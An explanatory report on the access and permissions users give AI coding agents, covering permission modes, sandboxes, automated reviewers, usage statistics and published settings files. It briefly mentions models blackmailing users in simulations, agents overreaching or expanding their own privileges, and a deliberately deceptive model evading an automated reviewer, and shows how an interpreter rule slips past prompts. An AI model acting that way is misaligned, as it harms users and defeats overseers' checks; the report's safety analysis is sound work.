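# Evidence on the permissions and access real users grant to AI agents

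## How an agent gets access, and why access matters to harm

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most current agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a program that connects the model to files, websites and other software. An agent can send an email or run a command itself, whereas a chatbot without tools can only draft the email or suggest the command, and a person decides whether to use it.

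To be useful, an agent needs access, meaning the files, accounts, credentials, money and systems it is technically able to use. Access also limits what the agent can damage, by mistake or otherwise. In laboratory simulations, some models have blackmailed their users. How much harm such behaviour could do outside the laboratory depends a good deal on what people let their agents access, and on whether anything stops an agent when it goes wrong.

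### From an instruction to a command

Suppose a programmer opens Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, in a project folder and asks it to remove whatever the project no longer needs. Claude Code sends the request to a Claude model, along with some information about the project. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its input. The first call might be for `ls`, which lists the folder's contents. Claude Code treats `ls` as read-only and runs it without asking the programmer. It returns the list to the model, which might read a few files and then call for `rm -r build old_drafts` to delete two subfolders. One request can set off dozens of such steps, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

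The model cannot delete anything by itself. Claude Code receives the call and checks it against the programmer's saved rules, starting with rules that forbid an action, then those that require asking first, then those that allow it. If no rule matches and the session is in Manual mode, Claude Code shows a permission prompt with the command and asks whether to proceed. The programmer can approve it once or refuse it, and can often also approve it and turn off future prompts for commands of that kind. If the programmer approves, the operating system runs the deletion under the programmer's own user account.

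The agent used its access to list, read and delete files, but it asked for permission only for the deletion. The programmer could also have stepped in earlier, by choosing a different folder or stricter rules, or during the work, by pressing Escape. But the programmer could not rely on the starting folder to confine the agent. Anthropic writes of the product, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." In Manual mode, the agent's file tools ask before they read or write outside that folder, but this boundary is only a prompt, and Anthropic warns that a command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

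### Access and autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving or directing each step. It varies separately from access, though the two are easy to confuse because the worrying case is an agent with a lot of both. An agent may hold the password to a company's bank account but have to ask a person before each use. Another may work all night unsupervised on an isolated machine with no network connection and one copy of some public code, so the most it can ruin is that copy.

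*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a related distinction between affordances, the resources an AI system can technically use, and permissions, the actions it is authorised to take. For example, a system might be able to open a social media site and read posts but not be allowed to publish any. A system can also have permission to publish but no way to reach the site. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, draws the distinction in terms of design, between an agent's "action space", which its tools define, and its autonomy, which comes from how someone has configured the system.

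In practice, a command line makes the two harder to separate. A tool that does one thing, such as looking up train times, gives an agent narrow access, and a person can see roughly what approving it means. A command line or a web browser is a general-purpose tool. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent with permission to run any code can do so without the user's knowledge. They recommend least privilege, the long-standing security rule that a user or program should get only the access its task needs. An agent tidying a folder needs to read and delete files only in that folder, but an ordinary command line also gives it access to the programmer's other documents, the network and any passwords stored in files.

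### The main permission arrangements

The simplest arrangement prompts the user to approve each action, or at least each action that changes something. Because these prompts pile up, products let users save an allow rule, which lets a type of action run without a prompt from then on. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the program usually writes the rule into a settings file in the project. The rule then applies to every later session there, so a hurried approval may still be in force months later.

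Some settings let an agent do a whole class of work without prompting the user. In the mode for accepting edits, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code changes files in the working folder and runs a handful of common commands there, including `rm`, without asking. The deletion in the tidying example would therefore go ahead. Another mode refuses everything that would normally need a prompt unless a rule already allows it. An agent in that mode never waits for a person, but it may be able to do very little.

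Bypass mode switches off the permission prompts, but in Claude Code, rules that forbid an action still apply, and an attempt to delete the user's home directory normally still triggers a prompt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a flag nicknamed "yolo" that removes both the prompts and the technical limits on what a command can touch. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that users can also turn off the prompts and keep the limits. A user who never sees a prompt may therefore be running either a confined agent or an unconfined one. "Full auto-approve" is a broader term than bypass mode and covers any session in which no action needs a person's approval, which may include some sessions under automated review.

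In automated review, a second model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic announced its version in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) and has since made it the usual starting mode in terminal sessions. In the tidying example, the reviewer would check the deletion before it ran. By default it blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session, though the user can lift the block with a message naming the exact deletion. It also considers limits the user has stated in conversation, such as "don't push". These limits can be lost when a long conversation is compressed to save space, so Anthropic advises saving a rule for any limit that must hold.

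OpenAI's reviewer has a narrower job, because it checks only actions that would otherwise have needed approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside the company, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within the agent's technical limits and ran unreviewed. The reviewer checked the other 720 and denied seven. A low denial rate could mean that agents behave well or that the reviewer misses overreach, where an agent goes beyond what its user asked for. The company therefore also tested the reviewer on invented cases of overreach, and it denied 90.3% of them. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do harm through actions that are not sent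 for review.

The technical limits come from a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks an agent can reach. On a user's own computer, Codex runs in a sandbox by default, with no network access and permission to write only in the current workspace. Claude Code users can turn one on for shell commands. Unlike an approval prompt, which changes an agent's autonomy, a sandbox changes its access and works even when nobody is paying attention. However, it doesn't protect the files inside it, so a sandboxed command can still delete the whole project folder.

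Agents also get access through logins. A chatbot that reads someone's email typically uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application act on an account without receiving its password. A coding agent may find passwords and access tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords) in the project's files. Developers can withhold some of these credentials from the agent and still let it work. Codex's cloud version makes stored secrets available while it sets up the machine and removes them before the agent starts. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the user's login for GitHub, the code-hosting site, never enters the machine. The agent gets a short-lived credential, and a server outside the machine attaches the real one to the agent's requests.

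### Five commercial agents compared

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) of the University of Washington tested how these arrangements behave in five products. In late May and early June 2026, they set up each agent in a clean environment with an account made for the test, granted it limited access (such as to a Gmail account or one folder), gave it tasks under each available setting, and then tried to revoke the access.

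| Agent | What the user could set | Who decided when an action came up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | The user, or sometimes a second model without notice |
| Claude Cowork, a desktop agent | Access to folders, with no way to withdraw it from a session | The user |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | No approval in advance | The user, every time |
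| ChatGPT, agent mode, which runs a remote browser | Nothing | The agent |
| Codex | Prompts, or automated review for a whole session | The user, unless automated review was on |

They found that the products tended towards two extremes. Either the user answered many prompts, or a model decided with little explanation and little chance for the user to adjust the decision. ChatGPT's agent mode opened Gmail in its browser without asking for approval, although OpenAI's chat mode required approval for that kind of access. Claude Cowork did not carry permissions over to new sessions, but they stayed in force when a user reopened an earlier session.

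The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action. The browser's log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An unsent draft does little harm. The result matters more for measurement, because someone who looked only at that user's settings would have wrongly concluded that a person approved every draft.

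Five walkthroughs can show that a behaviour exists, but they can't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. The products are closed, so Michael and Roesner had to infer from the outside how decisions were made. Companies also change these products quickly. Claude Code was not among the five. To see whether better designs were available, Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers and developers. None combined formally precise rules, enforcement that gives the same result every time, and little work for the user.

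### The harm chain

Access by itself hurts nobody. For an agent's misbehaviour to end in real damage, several things have to happen in order, and the chance that all of them happen is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(access | attempt) × P(not stopped | attempt, access) × P(not undone | attempt, access, not stopped)

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the chance that the agent attempts a harmful act, whether through a mistake, a bad goal or a prompt injection (text planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent). The second is the chance that it then has the access the act needs. The third is the chance that no person, rule, reviewer or sandbox stops the act. The fourth is the chance that nobody undoes the damage. The second and third factors multiplied together form the access link, which is the chance that an agent attempting a harmful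 act is able to do it and isn't stopped.

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) described a "Misuse Chain" of the steps between a person's bad intention and its effects, to work out where a restriction would do the most good. Stein applies similar reasoning to agents, arguing that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave and its tools determine whether that tendency can turn into a harmful action.

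The formula conditions on sessions where an agent attempts something harmful, and access in those sessions may differ from access in the average session. Average access understates the danger if people grant more access for long, complicated jobs and agents go wrong more often on those jobs. It overstates the danger if people keep risky jobs in a sandbox. Access can also change while the agent works. Stix and colleagues describe an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and can therefore expand its own privileges.

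File deletion shows why the last factor is separate from the others. If the agent in the tidying example mistakes a folder of unfinished work for leftovers, it has the access to delete the folder, and the mode for accepting edits does not stop it. Claude Code keeps snapshots so that users can reverse its edits, but Anthropic notes that these do not cover changes made by shell commands, so the rewind function cannot restore a folder deleted that way. The programmer would need a backup, or to have already saved the work in version control, software that stores earlier versions of files. Codex write-protects the folder where those versions are normally stored, so a mistaken deletion in the workspace would normally leave them intact.

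An agent often gets credentials from a file it has good reason to read, such as the `.env` file where many projects keep their passwords. Claude Code's automated reviewer lets the agent read this file and send each credential to the service it belongs to, but blocks attempts to send sensitive data elsewhere. If a credential does leak, the owner can cancel it but can't take back any data a stranger copied before then.

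An agent can make payments only if it has a tool that moves money. Stein's example is a tool from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services. A mistaken transfer of cryptocurrency can cause immediate and irreversible loss, so preventing that loss depends almost entirely on a person or a safeguard stopping the transfer before it happens. Codex always requires approval for a tool call that the tool's maker has labelled destructive, but this rule doesn't cover destructive calls that the maker hasn't labelled.

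Auto-approved commands affect the third factor, and the user may not notice. A programmer who uses devbox, a utility that runs other commands in a prepared environment, might save the rule `Bash(devbox run *)` to avoid approving every test run. Anthropic warns that the rule also matches `devbox run rm -rf .`, which deletes everything in the current folder. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority" of internal users whose rules allowed every command that began with the word "python". Since a Python command can do almost anything a program can do, such a rule comes close to bypass mode, even though the user's settings still show prompts switched on. These users worked at a leading AI company, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain the habit.

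### What different evidence can measure

Settings files and tool downloads show what access users granted, even if no agent used it. Stein counted downloads of agent tools but could not observe whether agents then called them. Usage logs record the access agents did use, along with some approvals and interruptions, but the companies that run the agents hold most of the logs. Surveys record what people say they would allow or think they allow, which may differ from what they do. Experiments can show how people respond to a prompt, which bears directly on the third factor, though participants with nothing of their own at stake may respond differently than they would at home. Of these sources, only incident reports record damage. Each report shows that access can lead to damage, but gives little idea of how often something stops it first, since few people write up a deletion that a prompt prevented.

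## Usage records from coding agents

Anthropic can see how people use Claude Code in more detail than anyone outside the company. It can link requests from the same session, time each stretch of work, and count how often a person approved an action or stopped the agent. The fullest public account of these records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default and users had to change a setting or save rules to avoid the prompts.

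### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Users who had run fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of their sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Anthropic describes these as sessions in which Claude ran without any manual approval, which presumably means mostly bypass mode. It isn't clear whether they also include sessions in which the user's allow rules covered everything the agent did. In either case, no second model checked the actions, because Anthropic had not yet released automated review.

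The figures come only from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone in that group who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. Some of these very heavy users may have disliked prompts from the start. The rise from 20% to 40% could therefore be partly because people relaxed their settings over time, and partly because some cautious or casual users never reached 750 sessions, which left bolder users in the comparison. Anthropic says the gradual increase suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that users may partly have been adjusting a cautious default to suit their preferences.

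More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, so the later fall may reflect new users rather than existing users becoming more cautious.

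The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic infers that it came from users' growing trust and ambition as well as from better models. It contrasts these times with an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", in which people give models less autonomy than the models could handle. It cautions that METR measured how hard the tasks were, not how long a model worked on them.

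The agent stopped to consult the user more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of all such stops). Another 12% were requests for missing credentials, tokens or other access, and 11% were requests for approval before acting. If the user agrees to such a request, the agent may end the session with more access than it had at the start.

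### A million tool calls, labelled by a model

Many companies build their own agents by having their software send requests to Anthropic's models through its public API. Anthropic can't tell which of these requests belong to the same session, so it studied tool calls individually, using a random sample of 998,481.

Anthropic had Claude read each call along with the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Claude then judged whether the agent appeared to have a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, whether a person appeared to be involved, and whether the action was reversible. It could also answer that it was unable to tell. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where possible, but privacy limits kept its researchers from reading the customers' calls themselves.

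By these labels, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may account for more of the complex tasks.

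The figures for human involvement are probably too high, and Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. When it checked a set of Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. This can happen when a conversation contains human writing that isn't directing the agent, such as messages the agent is moderating. If the figures are upper bounds, at least 27% of all calls, and at least 33% of calls on the most complex tasks, ran with nobody involved.

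But the labelling model could also miss oversight. A customer's staff might review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic doesn't see, and some safeguards might not appear in the text Claude read. So the upper bounds hold only for oversight visible in that text. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from tests. Anthropic doesn't know whether the financial trades in its sample took place, and it believes many apparent thefts of data were security evaluations.

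The 0.8% figure is a share of tool calls, not of jobs, and amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a job of 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are surely not spread evenly, since an agent that emails customers will take many of them and an agent that edits code may take none. Irreversible actions also aren't necessarily harmful, and most emails to customers are presumably fine.

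Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample, partly because coding agents read and edit files repeatedly. An agent that makes one unsupervised payment a day would rarely appear in the sample.

Anthropic also had Claude score each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores within each group of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which is surprisingly low given that trading can lose money irreversibly. Few groups scored high on both. Claude used its general judgement, with no fixed criteria for each level, and Anthropic advises using the scores only to compare actions with one another.

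### What users approve, and what they approve in advance

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) contains a second set of usage figures. The company published them to explain why it was replacing manual approval with automated review, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly. The programmer Simon Willison, in a 2026 piece with the same title, agreed that people tire of confirming things but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

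Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may well be right, but an approval rate isn't enough to show it, because someone who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% of them if that share of the commands were harmless.

Plans also give people more to disagree with. In Claude Code, the option for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning", and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the user can then say what to change. So many of the rejections may be requests for a revision rather than attempts to stop something dangerous. An experiment in which 1,053 paid testers faced a dangerous command is better evidence of whether people read the prompts.

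The other figures concern approval in advance:

- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.
- 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, as of June 2026.

The 25% is a share of sessions, so one person who opens ten sessions a day counts ten times. Some of those sessions may have run inside a container or on a spare machine, where bypass mode can do less damage. In the 62%, a user who once told Claude Code to stop asking about one test command counts the same as one who always switches off every prompt. Anthropic doesn't define "active", and it isn't clear whether the "users" in the 62% are the same people as in the 49.5%.

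The breadth of the rules is more uncertain. After the 49.5% figure, Anthropic writes that 5% "allow any shell command outright" and another 43% have rules for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs code. It is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of active users have a rule that allows nearly anything, and hardly anyone has only narrow rules. If they are shares of those with a rule, the total is about 24% of active users.

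A rule that allows an interpreter grants almost as much access as bypass mode. Suppose the programmer in the tidying example has saved the rule `Bash(python:*)`, which matches any command that begins with `python`, and the agent tries to delete the folder `old_drafts`. In Manual mode, `rm -r old_drafts` would trigger a prompt, but `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('old_drafts')"` deletes the same folder without one. A rule forbidding `rm` wouldn't block the second command either, because it starts with `python`. With a few more lines, the program could read a password file and send its contents over the network. A sandbox would still confine the program if the user had turned one on.

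Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists rules that it treats as permission to run arbitrary code, including blanket rules for the shell, for Python, Node and Ruby, and for the "run" commands of package managers, which install and run other people's code. Automated review ignores these rules because otherwise the reviewer would never see the commands that can do the most damage. Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

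The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. That pace can't last, since it would bring the share to 100% within a year. Some of the growth is built into the measure because it counts everyone who has ever created a rule. Someone who made one in January and forgot about it still counted in June.

### The default changed in August 2026

Anthropic first released automated review as a research preview in late March 2026. *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the mode was available on the Pro plan. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. From version 2.1.283 of the program, it has been the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. That version was out by 28 September, when *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described the new default.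 In late October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps the following week.

All the usage figures above therefore describe a product that worked differently. If Anthropic repeated the February count now, full auto-approve might include sessions both with and without an automated reviewer. Interpreter rules matter less while automated review is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. Claude probably asks fewer clarifying questions now too, because Anthropic says the mode nudges it to keep working without them.

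The new default doesn't apply to people who had already set a different starting mode, although on some plans Claude Code asks them once whether to switch. People who had made bypass mode their default could keep it, so the share of sessions starting in bypass mode, which was 25%, may have fallen less than the change of default suggests. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published newer figures on bypass mode, approvals or allow rules.

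It is tempting to put the February and August numbers on one line, but they count different things:

| Anthropic's figure | Share of what | Whose use | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, rising to over 40%, on full auto-approve | Interactive sessions | People who signed up after 19 September 2025, grouped by experience | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| 5%, rising to about 9%, interrupted | Turns | The same people | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
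| 93% approved | Permission prompts | Unspecified | Published March 2026 |
| 97% approved | Permission prompts | Unspecified | Published August 2026 |
| 25% started in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | Unspecified | Published August 2026 |
| 62% ever used bypass mode or "don't ask again" | Users | Unspecified | Published August 2026 |
| 49.5% with a shell allow rule | Users | "Active" command-line users | June 2026 |

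In the table, over 40% of experienced users' sessions ran on full auto-approve in February, and 25% of all users' sessions started in bypass mode by August. The lower August figure doesn't show that experienced users became more careful, because it includes newcomers and because some people who disliked prompts had moved to automated review since February.

The approval rates of 93% and 97% look more comparable, since both are shares of permission prompts, but the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful. The prompts users see depend on their saved rules and the mode they work in, and both were changing quickly. A better model would also propose fewer commands worth refusing.

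### Logs from outside Anthropic

Developers who use the open-source tool Entire can publish complete logs of their sessions with coding agents. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from more than 700 public code projects. Outsiders can inspect these logs, unlike Anthropic's. However, the sample is unusual because it consists of early adopters who chose to make their logs public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own code project. Sessions that users abandoned without saving any work are also likely to be missing.

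Baumann and colleagues analyzed Claude Code sessions separately to compare them with Anthropic's study. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. As in Anthropic's data, most turns were very short and a few were very long. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time.

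The two studies differ on whether Claude Code or its users stop the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In the public logs, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted, which Baumann and colleagues call surprising. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues counted how often Claude used its tool for asking the user questions, while Anthropic had Claude classify the stops. The public logs also run to September 2026, after automated review had begun to discourage questions.

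Across all the coding agents in the collection, shell commands made up more than 45% of nearly two million logged tool calls, mostly for file handling and version control. Tools that users had connected through MCP accounted for 1.4% of calls, and shell commands that reach other machines, such as `ssh` and `curl`, for 1.6%. The command line was by far the most important way for these developers' agents to affect anything, so broad shell rules are more worrying than the number of connected services.

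Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code activity data from companies that use Jellyfish's analytics software. It reports a median turn of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes, the latter about twice Anthropic's figure. The two sources' medians differ less than they appear to, because Jellyfish counts at least one minute for every turn, making its median the lowest value it could have recorded. Its times also include periods when the agent was idle, so a long turn doesn't necessarily contain many actions. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and deployment to finish, and another checked something every ten minutes without producing any output.

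Jellyfish also reports that 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile. It defines supervision as the share of a turn's time in which the user is actively involved, and counts 30% or less as low. Long turns score low almost automatically under this definition, because one minute of typing takes up half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 94-minute turn. Someone who watched the screen for an hour and a half without typing would count as barely supervising. The turn lengths are useful, but the supervision figures don't measure whether users were watching.

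How staff at AI companies use agents may indicate how other users will use them later. Trębacz and colleagues report that automated review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI by April 2026. Willison quotes Anthropic staff as saying that almost everyone there uses the company's equivalent of automated review. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), its developers also now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to consider a year earlier.

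### Whether experienced users stop overseeing their agents

Anthropic argues that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rate at which users interrupt the agent nearly doubled as they gained experience. If they had stopped paying attention, the rate should have fallen or stayed the same, so the increase is good evidence against the idea that experienced users mostly stop checking.

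Experienced users' higher rate of interruptions per turn is limited evidence that they monitor agents closely. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks need more correction. If their turns are longer, they also have more time to interrupt each one, so the rate per turn could rise even if the rate per minute stayed flat.

The extra interruptions may not come from the sessions on full auto-approve. Anthropic reported the two trends separately and did not give the interruption rate within those sessions. If 40% of experienced users' turns ran on full auto-approve and none were interrupted, a 15% interruption rate in the remaining turns would still produce the overall 9%. This extreme case is probably not what happened, but it is consistent with the published figures.

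Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have needed to step in less because the agent made fewer mistakes, so a change in the intervention rate alone doesn't prove that users became more or less vigilant.

Claude inferred from the sessions why people interrupted it, and the reasons mostly concerned the quality and speed of the work. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some corrections may have had that effect.

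In the public logs, much of the oversight came after the agent had finished. Baumann and colleagues found that users responded to about 46% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A model assigned those labels, and the researchers warn against taking them at face value. The rate was about the same when the agent had written nearly all the code, but that code had about three times as many newly introduced security flaws per line as code that a person and an agent wrote together. The projects may have differed in other ways, but people seem able to object often and still miss many flaws.

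People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. Users rejected 39% of plans, and in the public logs 14.7% of interrupted turns broke off just as the agent had finished a plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Similarly, in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

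In that study, each prompt led to about 12 actions for users with more expertise, compared with five for novices. Expertise meant command of the task, not experience with Claude Code. The model that rated expertise counted correcting Claude as one sign of it, so the study isn't independent evidence that experts correct Claude more.

Together, the records support a version of Anthropic's view in which experienced users supervise the direction and results of the work more than the individual steps. That suits ordinary coding, where a person can reject a bad edit afterwards, but it offers much less protection against the harms that access makes possible. Deleting the wrong folder or sending a password to the wrong server happens within those steps and can take less than a second, so a user who then interrupts the agent can prevent only its next action.

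Users also interrupt rarely compared with how often agents act. If each prompt leads to about ten actions, as it did on average in the larger study, a user who interrupts 9% of turns does so about once every 110 actions. This is a rough estimate because the two numbers come from different samples. Unless the user happens to interrupt just before a harmful action, a session on full auto-approve without automated review depends on the agent's own caution, rules that forbid particular actions, and any sandbox to prevent it.

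## Published settings files and agent tools

Anthropic publishes totals for its users' allow rules, but outsiders cannot see the rules themselves. Some rules are public anyway, because developers upload project folders to GitHub that contain their Claude Code settings. Many of the tools people build for agents are also public, as are their download counts. These public records show only what agents could have done.

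### What 18,470 settings files allow

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories, treated each line as a separate permission, and counted how often each permission appeared. All were named `settings.local.json`, the file where Claude Code keeps one user's permissions for one project. UpGuard dated its analysis 16 January 2026, before Anthropic released automated review.

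A file with a single rule looks like this:

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(rm:*)"]
  }
}
```

With this rule saved, any command that begins with `rm` runs without a prompt, so the agent in the tidying example could delete `old_drafts` or any other folder in the project. More than a fifth of the files contained the rule.

| Rule | Share of files | What it lets the agent do without a prompt |
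|---|---|---|
| `Bash(find:*)` | 29.0% | Search for files, and potentially run another command on each one |
| `Bash(rm:*)` | 22.2% | Delete files and folders |
| `Bash(curl:*)` | 21.3% | Download from, or upload to, any web address |
| `Bash(git push:*)` | 19.7% | Send saved changes to a repository on another machine, such as GitHub's |
| `Bash(python:*)` or `Bash(python3:*)` | 14.5% | Run any Python program |
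| `Bash(node:*)` | 14.4% | Run any JavaScript program |
| `Bash(bash:*)` | 2.6% | Run any shell command |

Many users were more careful with web access and limited the agent's page-fetching tool to documentation sites. However, 11.4% of files allowed every site or a very broad one such as github.com, where anyone can post.

UpGuard mainly worries that a prompt injection could make the agent download malicious code, run it, and push it to the developer's other projects, from which it could spread to more people. UpGuard doesn't report how many files allowed all three steps, but a rule allowing Python could be enough by itself, since it comes close to bypass mode. Between 14.5% and 31.5% of the files let the agent run almost any code without asking, depending on how much the Python, Node and shell rules overlapped.

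UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), claims more than the data support. The one-in-five findings are for deletion and for pushing changes, and neither permission amounts to unrestricted access. The rules for Python, Node and the shell come close, so one in five may be about right, but UpGuard didn't publish the combined figure. It also counted files, not developers, and a developer with ten projects could account for ten files. The press release also advertises UpGuard's product for finding overly broad permissions, so the company gains if readers are alarmed.

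It also describes the rule for `git push` as skipping human review. The rule lets the agent send its changes without a prompt, but later review depends on the project. Many teams require a second person to approve a change before it joins the main version of the code.

### Whose files they are

Developers normally keep local settings files private by telling Git, the version control software, not to upload them. UpGuard presumes that the developers who published theirs didn't bother because the files contained no passwords. But 8,341 permissions in the files included a username in a file path, and some revealed the person's legal name or employer, so at least some owners probably hadn't looked closely at what they were publishing.

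People who overlook a settings file when they publish a project may also be quick to accept broad rules, so the sample may overstate how permissive Claude Code users are. Many people in the sample may be beginners or hobbyists with little on their machines worth protecting. The sample also leaves out people who answer every prompt and save nothing, because it includes only projects with a local settings file.

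Other omissions have the opposite effect. People who start every session in bypass mode have no need to save rules, and those who keep broad rules in a settings file for all projects don't have those rules in any project folder. Private repositories, where companies keep most of their code, are also missing, which could skew the evidence in either direction.

Published settings files don't look wildly more permissive than ordinary ones, though the evidence allows only a rough check. Anthropic found interpreter rules for 43% of the users it counted, well above UpGuard's shares for Python and Node in published files. The figures can't be compared directly, because Anthropic counted users, who may have several projects, and counted them months later.

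### What an allow rule leaves out

An allow rule removes a prompt, but other settings may still limit the command. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a complete settings file for researchers that allows `Bash(*)`, meaning every shell command. Its allow rules alone would make it one of the most permissive files in UpGuard's collection. But it also blocks web searches, `curl` and reading from the folders that usually hold login keys, and it turns on a sandbox. The sandbox matters more than the ban on `curl` because a Python program could get around the ban.

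Only 1.1% of the files UpGuard collected contained a rule forbidding an action. That probably understates how many users have such a rule. Claude Code offers to save an allow rule when it shows a prompt, but users have to think of a forbidding rule in advance, and they may well put it in a file that covers every project. UpGuard doesn't report how many files turned on a sandbox.

The software also influences how broad the rules are. UpGuard notes that Claude Code may suggest a rule covering a command with any arguments, so a user who wanted to stop being asked about one Python script can end up allowing all of them. By contrast, OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, uses a list of about 130 command patterns to keep saved rules narrow, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. For example, a user who chooses to always allow a commit gets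 a rule for `git commit` rather than every `git` command.

However, OpenCode users need few saved rules, because by default OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project folder. It prompts mainly when the agent reaches outside the folder, reads a `.env` file or seems stuck in a loop, and it has no sandbox. An OpenCode user with an empty settings file has therefore granted more than a Claude Code user who has saved two or three narrow rules, so researchers can't compare users of different products by counting saved rules.

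### Academic studies of configuration files

Researchers have proposed using settings files much as UpGuard did. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests comparing projects that give agents a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. It also notes that some developers publish their personal settings in separate repositories, which could provide some of the information missing from project files.

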